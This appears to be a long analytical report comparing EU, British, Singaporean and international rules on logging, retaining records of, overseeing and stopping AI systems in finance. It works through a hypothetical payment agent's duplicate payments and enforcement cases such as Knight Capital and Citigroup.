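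Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, thinks low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly. That is easy to accept for a chatbot that drafts internal emails, but it doesn't help with the harder task of deciding how much proof the payment agent needs.

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) thinks examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely, even though federal agencies stopped short of writing rules. The payment case gives this view some support, because an examiner can ask who approved a threshold without needing a new theory of language models.

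Critics reply that examiners will ask for proof whatever the guidance covers, so silence mainly hurts banks, which have to guess what examiners want. The American Banker article argues that the risk comes from removing an ill-fitting framework without replacing it, rather than from the removal itself. It also warns that SR 26-2 could come to function as a rule, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act despite being labeled guidance. The finding doesn't establish this, because the Act's definition of a rule includes many nonbinding statements. The way examiners used SR 11-7 is better evidence, since banks came to treat it as nearly mandatory.

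Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must address the technology's risks even though regulators have signalled that it moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. A bank can respond by writing its own standard of proof before it uses an agent and showing that standard to the examiner early. But a small bank with no specialists may not know what to write, and two banks could set very different standards for the same agent.

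*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to reverse the federal banking agencies' approach. The agencies' 2026 guidance had left out agentic AI. The OCC's framework has since brought agentic AI into its examinations, which addresses part of the complaint. The framework does not create a duty, but Congress could, as it did for refusals of credit.

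Such a duty need not describe the technology. Congress required lenders to give reasons in the 1970s, and the requirement has not become obsolete even though lenders have since moved from loan officers' notes to scorecards and then to machine learning. A rule that a bank must record who approved each change to an agent's limits, and when, could last as long. A rule on how often reviewers must catch planted errors, or how many times to rerun a refused application, would be much more likely to need rewriting, so flexible guidance suits those questions better.

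## What European, British and Singaporean rules require firms to record

The EU already requires some firms to record who approved each material change to an automated system, but only if the system trades financial instruments. From December 2027, its newer AI law will cover many loan refusals, but not corporate payments. Britain and Singapore rely more on named managers and on supervisors' expectations.

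These rules contain four duties that firms often run together:

- Logging: building a system that records events automatically.
- Retention: keeping those records for long enough.
- Intervention: having people who can override or stop the system.
- Declaration: stating, to the public or within the firm, whether the controls work.

A firm can meet one of these duties and fail the others. The distributor's agent recorded its own notes, but the vendor deleted them after 30 days, which was too soon to meet the retention duty. A bank could keep perfect logs for ten years and have nobody on duty with the power to stop the agent. A board could declare its controls effective without having seen any logs or tested any stop button.

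### The AI Act's articles on logs and oversight

Most of the record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" AI systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. If a German bank buys the loan agent from a vendor to assess individuals, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

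| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its life | A test that produces the expected log entries |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | A test of the override and stop functions |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | The logs |
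| 26 | Deployer | Assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | Names, training records, drills and the logs |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A loan agent's log could therefore comply without showing who approved a lower cut-off for refusals, or containing enough to establish why the agent refused an applicant.

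Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 adds that the deployer must give them the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover most of what makes a review meaningful, but neither mentions the reviewer's time. A bank that gave a well-trained loan officer 600 files a day would have to argue that it had still provided the necessary "support".

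Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. The bank must be able to show that its officers could have overridden a refusal, and it can use a drill to prove this. But it may not have to show that anyone considered a particular applicant. Article 22 of the GDPR can require more for a decision based solely on automated processing.

The six-month minimum is short. If the agent refuses a loan on 14 May, the bank may legally delete the log in mid-November unless another law or the agent's purpose requires the bank to keep it longer. An applicant who complains in December, or an auditor who tests the year's controls in January, could then find no log to inspect.

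However, a bank or other financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of its records under financial services law, which may require it to keep them longer. It also meets Article 26's duty to monitor the system if it complies with those governance rules. It must still assign competent people to oversee the agent, so it would need evidence of who they were and what authority they had.

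A bank that builds its own agent by giving a general-purpose language model the job of assessing individual borrowers can become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to meet the duties in Articles 12 and 14 itself and could not leave them to the model vendor.

Article 27 also requires lenders that assess individuals to describe in writing, before they first use the system, how they will use it, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if a risk materialises. A supervisor could later compare that document with what the loan officers did.

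### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and the EU adopted one. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit assessment and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

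The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market or in service before the high-risk rules apply. Outside the public sector, these systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that relies on this exemption will need to prove when the loan agent entered service and what has changed since. If the vendor replaces the underlying model every few months, the bank may have to keep careful records of each change to show that the exemption still applies.

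Some protections for applicants apply before 2027. The GDPR already applies, and the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. Where a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the directive gives the consumer the right to get an explanation, express a view and ask for a review. The lender will find it hard to explain a refusal if it has kept no record of the reasons.

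### Why the payment agent falls outside the Act's high-risk list

Annex III covers AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, except AI that detects financial fraud. It also covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not list corporate payments, accounting entries, loans to companies or trading.

Articles 12 and 14 would therefore cover an AI system that refuses someone a €2,000 loan, but not the distributor's agent, even if it made millions of dollars in duplicate payments. This reflects the Act's purpose of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A duplicate payment mainly harms the company that made it, and that company is already subject to accounting law and audits.

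Because of the exclusion, a company cannot use the AI Act as a checklist for all its financial AI. If the distributor told its auditor that the agent was "not high-risk", the auditor would learn only how the EU classifies the agent, which has no bearing on whether the $1.9 million in duplicates shows a material weakness.

### What trading firms must record

Firms that trade by algorithm already have all four duties. They come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets, and from RTS 6, a binding regulation that supplies the detail:

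- Changes. For any material change to its trading software, the firm's records must show when it happened, who made it, who approved it and what changed.
- Authorisation. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update.
- Monitoring. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.
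- Kill function. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.
- Reconciliation. The firm must compare its own trading logs with information from trading venues, brokers and clearing firms.
- Validation. Every year the risk function must write a report on the firm's algorithms and controls, internal audit must examine it, and senior management must approve it.

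RTS 6 requires trading firms to record who approved a material change to an algorithm, which is the one fact missing from the distributor's log of 14 May. If a trading firm lowered an algorithm's confidence threshold and the change was material, a log entry that didn't name the approver would breach RTS 6 even if no trade lost money. Reconciliation also provides evidence of coverage.

The kill function cancels unexecuted orders but cannot undo a completed trade, just as switching off the agent does not recall a payment the distributor has already made. A timed drill would show whether staff could use the kill function soon enough. RTS 6 also requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee restarts it. The throttle suits runaway trading better than the distributor's duplicates, since each was only one extra payment to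 a genuine supplier.

EU firms must keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs. High-frequency traders must also record their orders in a prescribed format. But order data show what a firm did, not necessarily why its AI system did it. If an agent buys 3,000 shares after reading an altered headline, the firm might keep a record of the order for five years without keeping the headline.

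### When a person intervenes in a trade

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority published a briefing on how national supervisors should apply these rules. ESMA (2026) focuses on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, the areas where supervisors had diverged. It also touches on AI because firms increasingly use it in algorithmic trading. The briefing reflects a joint review by supervisors that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*.

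Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The definition excludes algorithms that only route orders to a venue or process completed trades (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026). If an algorithm sets any other parameter, ESMA considers the trading algorithmic even when people intervene (JD Supra, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*).

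If an AI agent proposes buying 3,000 shares at €20 and a trader clicks "confirm", the firm still needs the tests, monitoring and kill function under ESMA's reading. Exaggerating the trader's role would not remove those requirements, whereas a lender might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by exaggerating a loan officer's role.

A firm could contest this reading, because the legal definition also contains the words "with limited or no human intervention". If the trader had spent an hour checking the price and quantity, the intervention might not count as "limited". According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing is non-binding and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it, but CMS advises them to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. A firm that disagreed would still need good evidence of what the trader did,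 so contesting the reading would save it little effort on records.

### A British manager's reasonable steps

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main rules on control in finance assign responsibility to individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a bank, insurer or investment firm has a written statement of responsibilities. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce the regime. The PRA, which is part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

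A named individual remains legally accountable for outcomes in their area however the firm produces them, writes Loftus, in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* Loftus is general counsel at St James's Place, a wealth manager. But accountability here does not mean automatic liability. To penalise a manager under the regime's duty of responsibility, the regulator must establish three things:

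- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The regulator has the burden of proof. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they took reasonable steps, but dropped the idea in 2016. Managers still want evidence, because the regulator will ask what they did and may not accept an unsupported answer.

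Suppose the operations chief of a British bank is responsible for the payment agent. Her evidence of reasonable steps might include:

- A dated delegation that made the controller responsible for thresholds, with reasons for thinking the controller competent.
- A note from before launch asking who could change the threshold, and the answer.
- Monthly reports that showed duplicates separately, rather than only total payments.
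- An instruction to stop the agent or restore the old threshold, sent soon after a report revealed the problem.

The FCA judges a manager against what a competent manager would have done in her position at the time, so her best evidence would be records from before the duplicates came to light. Those records can also count against her. If she received a report of 60 duplicates on 3 June and did nothing until July, the report proves that she had the chance to act.

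The operations chief's duty concerns how she runs the activity and doesn't require her to check every payment. Loftus's worry that generative and agentic AI works too fast for any human oversight function to match is therefore a less serious objection. She could let the agent make 36,000 payments without reading one invoice and still have taken reasonable steps. Reading 100 invoices a week might not be enough if she never asked who controlled the threshold. Loftus asks lawyers, risk staff and compliance teams to examine whether the controls are sound and whether people intervene at the right points. Their findings would support the operations chief's case better than a record of how many invoices she had read.

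### Models and records under British supervision

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. They should keep an inventory of models, classify each by risk, set clear governance, document how models are developed, validate them independently and limit the damage from weak ones. They should also name a senior manager with overall responsibility, which links the statement to the Senior Managers regime.

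SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the American guidance SR 26-2. A model's output can be qualitative, so a system that reads an application and writes "refuse" can count as a model. The PRA did not exclude generative AI. If the German bank's British subsidiary came under SS1/23, it would have good reason to include both the loan agent and the payment agent's matching score in its model inventory.

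Under the statement, banks should also consider applying some of the principles to complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on decisions. The distributor's rule, which pays when the score is 0.90 or above and the amount is under $25,000, is probably too simple to count as one. But a validator who assessed only the score would miss the most important change of the quarter, so a sensible bank would validate the score and the threshold together.

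According to SS1/23, documentation should let an independent person with relevant expertise understand a model, identify its assumptions and limits, and replicate its results. This is hard to achieve for a language model that a vendor hosts. A bank could document its prompt, test cases and error rates, but it may be unable to reproduce every answer. Recording what it cannot reproduce would be more useful than claiming full replicability. SS1/23 sets expectations rather than rules, so the bank can discuss alternatives with its supervisor.

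The FCA requires firms to keep orderly records of their business, services and transactions that are sufficient for it to check whether they followed the rules. Firms must keep records of investment business covered by MiFID for at least five years. For other business, the FCA's guidance is to keep records for as long as they are relevant to their purpose.

These rules predate AI agents and do not mention prompts or model versions, so a lender must keep them only if the FCA could not check compliance without them. If the lender's only explanation of a refusal is "the agent declined the application", the FCA could hardly judge whether the lender treated the applicant properly, so there is a strong case for keeping more. Separately, the lender must keep a record of any complaint, and of the steps it took in response, for three years. A record that starts with the complaint will not show what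 the agent read when it refused the loan.

### Provision 29 and the board's declaration

The UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council publishes, applies to many companies listed in London. Under Provision 29, the board should monitor and review all material controls, including financial, operational, reporting and compliance controls. The annual report should then contain:

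- A description of how the board did this.
- A declaration of whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date.
- A description of any that were not, and what the company has done or will do about them.

The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. For a company whose year ends in December, the first declaration will cover the position at 31 December 2026 and appear in 2027.

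If the distributor were listed in London, its board would first have to decide whether the payment controls were material, a choice the FRC leaves to boards. The board might decide they were not if it looked only at the $1.9 million, but might reach the opposite conclusion if it considered everything the agent could pay. Its reasons are also evidence, because the board makes no declaration about a control it leaves off its list of material controls.

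As under section 404, a company that fixed its controls in July could properly declare them effective in December, even if nobody can show that they worked in May. But under Provision 29, the board should also describe how it monitored the controls, which could prompt a careful director to ask about the duplicates.

Provision 29 is broader than section 404 because it extends beyond financial reporting. A listed bank might have to consider whether its controls over loan refusals were effective. But Provision 29 is weaker in that it doesn't require an outside auditor to attest to the board's declaration. The listing rules require companies to comply with the Code or explain why they haven't, so a board can decline to make the declaration if it gives its reasons.

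A declaration about controls does not prove that they worked. A director would want to see control tests, exceptions and independent challenge before agreeing to it. If the only support is emails from managers confirming that their own controls were effective, the board has mostly collected inquiry evidence.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and risk management systems, while Sections 5 and 6 cover controls over the life of an AI system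 and the firm's capabilities (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of AI from third parties, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) emphasises that a firm remains accountable for a vendor's AI in the services it delivers. The firm would therefore still be accountable for a failure caused by the vendor changing the model.

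The November 2025 draft gives a better idea of the records involved. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, it covers an up-to-date inventory of AI, independent review before deployment, monitoring afterwards and controls over changes. Firms would assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it, before and after taking controls into account. The payment agent would rank high on reliance, because nobody else checks 36,000 of its payments. If the bank added a weekly search for duplicates, the remaining risk would fall, and the difference between the two assessments would show how much the bank expected the search to reduce it.

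The draft excluded tools that follow only predefined rules, but an AI system could combine a model with other components. The payment agent, including its threshold, would fall within the definition, even though the threshold alone would not. This boundary is more practical than one that separates the score from the rule that acts on it.

Baker McKenzie also reports that the draft asked firms to document AI development so that others could reproduce and audit it. This documentation would help a reviewer understand how the bank built and tested its loan agent. It would not necessarily preserve the documents the agent read before refusing a particular applicant, so the bank would need a separate record of that decision.

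Under the draft MAS guidelines, credit decisions would face stricter standards of explainability, fairness, human oversight and testing, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. MAS guidelines are not law, so failing to follow them is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, although it can affect how MAS assesses a firm's risk. An applicant refused credit could not rely on them in the way an American applicant relies on the legal duty to give reasons.

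### Singapore's proposals for agents

MAS has worked with the industry on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that comes closer to specifying records of individual decisions. It covers how an agent's actions are authorised, when human oversight starts, and what firms record when an agent makes a consequential decision. MAS did not commit to making SAFR mandatory or give a timetable when asked about the possibility, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

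In November 2026 MAS also announced work on a protocol to help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). If the distributor's agent sent an order to its bank, the bank might be able to confirm that the agent belonged to the distributor and was authorised to pay up to $25,000. There would then be a record outside the distributor of the agent's authority at that moment.

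That would stop an impostor or an agent exceeding its limit, but it would not have stopped the 212 duplicates, because the real agent made each payment for an amount it was allowed to pay. The protocol could help with the threshold only if the mandate included the threshold and the distributor had to tell the bank each time it changed, which few companies would want to do.

### The Financial Stability Board's menu

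National supervisors may look to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) for a common approach. The FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) lists 12 practices for financial institutions, including clear responsibilities, risk assessment, data governance, performance monitoring and human oversight. It presents these as a "menu", not an international standard. Firms should apply them in proportion to their size and complexity and to the importance of each use, and must still follow local law.

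Human oversight should suit the risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each system. Where a system is hard to explain, the FSB suggests considering a more explainable one or adding other controls. For example, a bank could use a scorecard that gives repeatable reasons for a refusal, or it could add a control such as planting errors to test its loan officers.

In its *Response to Consultation*, Certavixx Technologies supports the 12 practices but objects that they include no way for a board or supervisor to verify that each practice operated when someone made a decision. It wants time-stamped evidence linked to each practice, and a new assessment after any defined change, such as a new model or permission. As a vendor, Certavixx has a commercial interest in the subject, but its objection matches the auditor's distinction between design and operation, because a bank could adopt all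 12 practices on paper and still be unable to show who approved 0.90.

Certavixx also wants a minimum that every firm must meet. Without one, a firm with excellent training and data governance could choose from the menu and leave its emergency stop untested. Some controls do seem to need a mandatory minimum, since good training doesn't make up for an emergency stop that fails. But mandatory minimums would bring the menu closer to a standard, which the FSB says it does not intend to set. National authorities would be better placed to impose them, because they can also enforce them.

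According to the same response, the FSB's suggestions for agents include approval checkpoints, audit trails, kill switches and having two people authorise financial transactions. At the distributor, the two-person rule would suit threshold changes better than each of the 36,000 automatic payments.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must show what | To whom | How long records last | Does it bind? |
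|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: the system logs events and people can oversee it. Deployers: competent people oversee it | National authorities, usually the financial supervisor for a bank | Logs: at least six months, with financial firms keeping them among their regulatory records | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for credit assessment |
| MiFID II and RTS 6 | Trading firms: they test, approve, monitor and can stop their algorithms | National financial supervisors | Order and transaction data: five years | Yes, though ESMA's briefing does not |
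| Senior Managers regime | Regulators: a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Managers need evidence to answer | The FCA or PRA brings the case | No single period for evidence of reasonable steps | Yes |
| SS1/23 | Certain banks: they identify, validate and control their models | The PRA | No single period | No, it sets expectations |
| FCA record-keeping rules | Firms: orderly records from which the FCA can check compliance | The FCA | Five years for MiFID business, otherwise as long as relevant | Yes, apart from the guidance |
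| Provision 29 | Boards: whether material controls were effective at the balance sheet date | Shareholders | No single period | Comply or explain |
| Singapore's guidelines | Financial institutions: they oversee AI and control its risks | MAS | Other laws may set periods | No, but they affect supervision |
| FSB practices | Nobody has to show anything under them | Boards may use them as a reference | None | No |

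In the payment case, most of these rules would not apply to the distributor, because it is not a financial firm and its agent neither trades nor assesses individuals. If it were a British public company, the Companies Act would still require it to keep accounting records for six years, including day-to-day entries of the money it spends. Those records should show both payments of invoice 7731, but the Act does not specifically require a record of who approved the threshold. If the distributor were listed in London, Provision 29 would also apply to it.

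A British bank using the same payment agent would have to identify the responsible senior manager and keep records the FCA could use, and the PRA might ask about the matching model. A Singaporean bank would prepare for similar questions from MAS. None of these regimes requires firms to record the approver's name as clearly as RTS 6 does for trading software. A bank that already records who changed its trading algorithms, when, what they changed and who approved it could record the same facts for payment thresholds with little extra work.

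For a refused loan, the applicant's location matters more. In the EU, the lender must already comply with the GDPR, and the AI Act's duties on logs and oversight will take effect in December 2027 unless the grace period applies. In Britain, the 2025 Act's safeguards apply if nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision, and the FCA can examine the lender's records and the manager's conduct. In Singapore, MAS would question the lender's controls under the guidelines, but they give the applicant no direct claim.

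A bank that lends in all three places might want one decision record that meets the strictest rule on each point. That works well for model versions, approvals and threshold changes, which contain little personal data, but less well for applicants' bank statements and credit reports, which may need a different deletion date in each country because of limits on storing personal data.

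## How control is judged after a failure

Rules like these determine what a firm should record before anything goes wrong. After a failure, an investigator uses whatever records exist to decide whether people were in control. Neither a bad outcome nor a good one proves whether they were, and Citigroup's London trading business has provided an example of each.

In January 2021 a software bug at one firm switched off a control against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months, during which the lack of duplicates looked like the result of a working control. In May the system generated more than a million orders from a single client's trade, at about 600 a second, and the stock exchange spotted the problem before the firm did, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

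A year later, a trader at the same firm accidentally created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. Automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of it, or 94%, according to figures in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). Several of the firm's controls had worked as designed, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and lost $48 million.

Regulators date a failure of control separately from the loss. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that Knight, an American broker, had been breaking the rules for more than a year before a software error cost it over $460 million in August 2012. The PRA dated Citigroup's breaches from April 2018, four years before its mistaken order.

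### Three possible findings

An investigator who is not satisfied with a control can reach one of three findings about it:

- The company never designed an adequate control. Knight had no procedure for checking that new trading software had reached every server.
- The company had a control, but people did not carry it out. Citigroup required a committee to approve changes to a limit on its electronic price quotes. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes without asking the committee.
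- People may have carried out the control, but the company cannot show it. Citigroup's risk staff had to challenge the reasons for its trading limits every year, and an outside review found that evidence of this challenge did not always exist.

A company has to build a control that is missing, enforce one that people ignore, and start keeping records of one that it hasn't documented. Citigroup's traders didn't know that they needed approval, so a better approval form would not have helped them. One failure can lead to all three findings, each about a different control.

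None of the findings depends on a loss. The PRA counted the 985 changes as a breach without linking them to any losing trade, and only 31 raised the limit.

When a company cannot show that a control operated, the consequences depend on who has the burden of proof. An auditor will not rely on the control without evidence that it operated. A regulator that wants to impose a penalty generally has to prove a breach, but many rules require companies to keep records, so a missing record is often a breach itself. Knight Capital had to keep a written description of its controls, and the SEC treated its incomplete description as a separate violation.

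### The first days after discovery

If the distributor discovers its duplicates on 6 July, it can stop the damage without altering the evidence by asking its bank to hold the agent's payments. Repairing the agent immediately could change that evidence and make the damage worse. Knight's staff tried an immediate repair during the 2012 error, while their system was still sending orders. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the same fault on those servers too.

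It should then ask for its records to be preserved, because the vendor deletes the agent's notes after 30 days. A request on 6 July saves the notes from 6 June onwards, but the vendor will already have deleted those for the second payment of invoice 7731, made on 4 June. The request should also cover the bank, the purchasing system and the relevant people's emails. Destroying records at this stage can be worse than the original failure. Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun.

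Next, the company should freeze the model and its configuration by copying the prompts, thresholds, version numbers and list of people with access, then blocking further changes, especially by anyone whose work is in question. The law firm Foley describes the 2025 indictment of a former employee of the hedge fund manager Two Sigma. According to the indictment, the employee altered Two Sigma's investment models and, when Two Sigma discovered the changes, made more to conceal them. A freeze in July captures only July's system, though, so the company must already have a record of the 14 May version.

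The company also has to identify every affected decision. If the threshold is suspect, these include every payment that only the lower figure allowed, even the correct ones and any made since 30 June. If the vendor may have replaced the model, every automatic payment since then is affected. To identify these payments, the company needs the scores and version numbers already in the log.

Citigroup could account for each order in its mistaken basket because its systems had recorded them all:

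| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits blocked orders before they reached the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Knight was worse off on the morning of its error because the unwanted trades went into an account that also held positions from other sources, and staff could not quickly tell them apart.

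Establishing who approved what depends even more on existing records, especially the settings log and the approvals register. An account given later is weak evidence of what somebody knew in May, so it makes sense to collect these documents before interviewing anyone and to note what each witness has already read about the failure.

Finally, the company corrects the problem and discloses it. The distributor can recover money from suppliers and correct its ledger using evidence that will probably survive, such as bank statements. It should date each repair so that nobody later mistakes the controls in place in July for those in place in May. Citigroup, for example, cut one limit on 5 May 2022, three days after the error, tightened another on 6 May, and added two that had been missing on 13 May.

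A repair can also be too narrow. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. The SEC criticised this omission after Knight's much larger loss ten months later. Restoring the threshold to 0.95 would be similarly narrow if the distributor still had no search for duplicates and anyone with the shared login could lower the threshold again.

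The distributor would disclose the failure to its auditor and audit committee, and publicly if it was important enough. A bank would normally tell its supervisor as well. Prompt disclosure requires few old records, but its accuracy depends on all the earlier steps.

### Four decided cases

The cases below range from a conventional order router to AI lending models. None concerns an agent built on a language model, so they are only indirect evidence of how a regulator would judge one.

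| Case | Technology | Loss | Penalty or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2013 | Older automation: software that routed share orders | Over $460 million | $12 million |
| Citigroup, 2024 | A human trader and a conventional trading algorithm | $48 million | £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA |
| Two Sigma, 2025 | Computer models for investing, which an employee altered | $165 million repaid to funds and accounts | $90 million |
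| Earnest, 2025 | AI models and human loan officers | No figure for applicants' losses | $2.5 million, with the allegations denied |

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

The SEC's 2010 market access rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must establish, document and maintain controls that are reasonably designed to manage the risks, including limits on the firm's total exposure and checks for erroneous or duplicate orders. They must also review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Because the test is whether the controls are reasonably designed, a violation does not depend on whether the broker lost money. The SEC (2013) said its case against Knight Capital was the first under the rule.

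Before trading began on 1 August 2012, a technician had copied new software to seven of Knight Capital's eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant to activate the new software instead activated an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests, and Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. No written procedure required a second technician to check the installation. The SEC thought such a check could have prevented the episode.

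Knight also had warnings in the form of 97 emails naming the old program, which its system sent to staff between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The emails were excellent records made at the time, but they proved only that Knight had had a chance to stop the error. A warning works as a control only if somebody has the job of reading it and the power to act on it.

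Senior staff at Knight were also watching the trades, and saw large positions building up soon after the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight had assessed its controls a year earlier and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. This did little to test whether the controls were well designed, and a list of existing controls can't reveal that one is missing. Knight also failed to document the assessment well enough for later reviewers to find the gaps.

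The penalty was about 2.6% of the loss. For Knight, the missing check was far more expensive than the enforcement action.

### Citigroup and the trader who clicked OK

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. The trader then looked at a field that should have shown the true value of the resulting basket of shares. Because a price feed was down, the field showed minus 58 million, which was close enough to the expected number to look right.

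A window appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the optional ones with one click. The next window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An accurate log of those clicks would show that a person had approved the order twice. The last window contained the figure that revealed the mistake, so giving a reviewer the right information is not always enough.

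In London, the firm lacked a limit on a basket's total value that no trader could override, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident, and the firm could hardly argue that it was unaware of such a control.

Other controls existed but failed in practice. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order.

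In 2021 the firm's internal auditors found that the teams responsible could not demonstrate adequate annual testing of trading controls or adequate testing of material changes to trading systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that the firm tested each system separately and never tested how an order moved from one system to the next.

The closest parallel to the distributor's case is a limit that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. In March 2020 a trading desk raised the limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. It was known who changed the limit and why, and the reason was sensible. But nobody reviewed the new limit until after the error two years later, and by then it was letting through orders that the old one would have suspended. So even with a complete record of the approval on 14 May, the distributor would still have to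 explain what it did afterwards.

The FCA's calculation gives some idea of how much a firm's repairs can reduce its fine. The FCA started with £72.1 million, which was 15% of the firm's £480.8 million in relevant revenue. It then cut this by 45%, after weighing the firm's earlier fines against its repairs, its cooperation and the PRA's separate penalty. A 30% discount for settling early brought the fine to £27.8 million. The FCA did not say how much of the 45% was for the repairs alone.

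### Two Sigma's models and Earnest's loans

According to the SEC (2025), Two Sigma failed to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its investment models. Employees had identified the problems by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The firm's $90 million penalty also covered a separate breach of the rules that protect whistleblowers.

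The main finding is that Two Sigma lacked adequate controls over changes, and the type of model made little difference to that finding. A language model whose prompts anyone could edit would have the same problem. The failure was worse because the firm knew about the problem and had more than four years to act. The distributor is in a similar position from July onwards. Once it knows that someone using a shared login can lower the threshold, a second unexplained change will be much harder to excuse.

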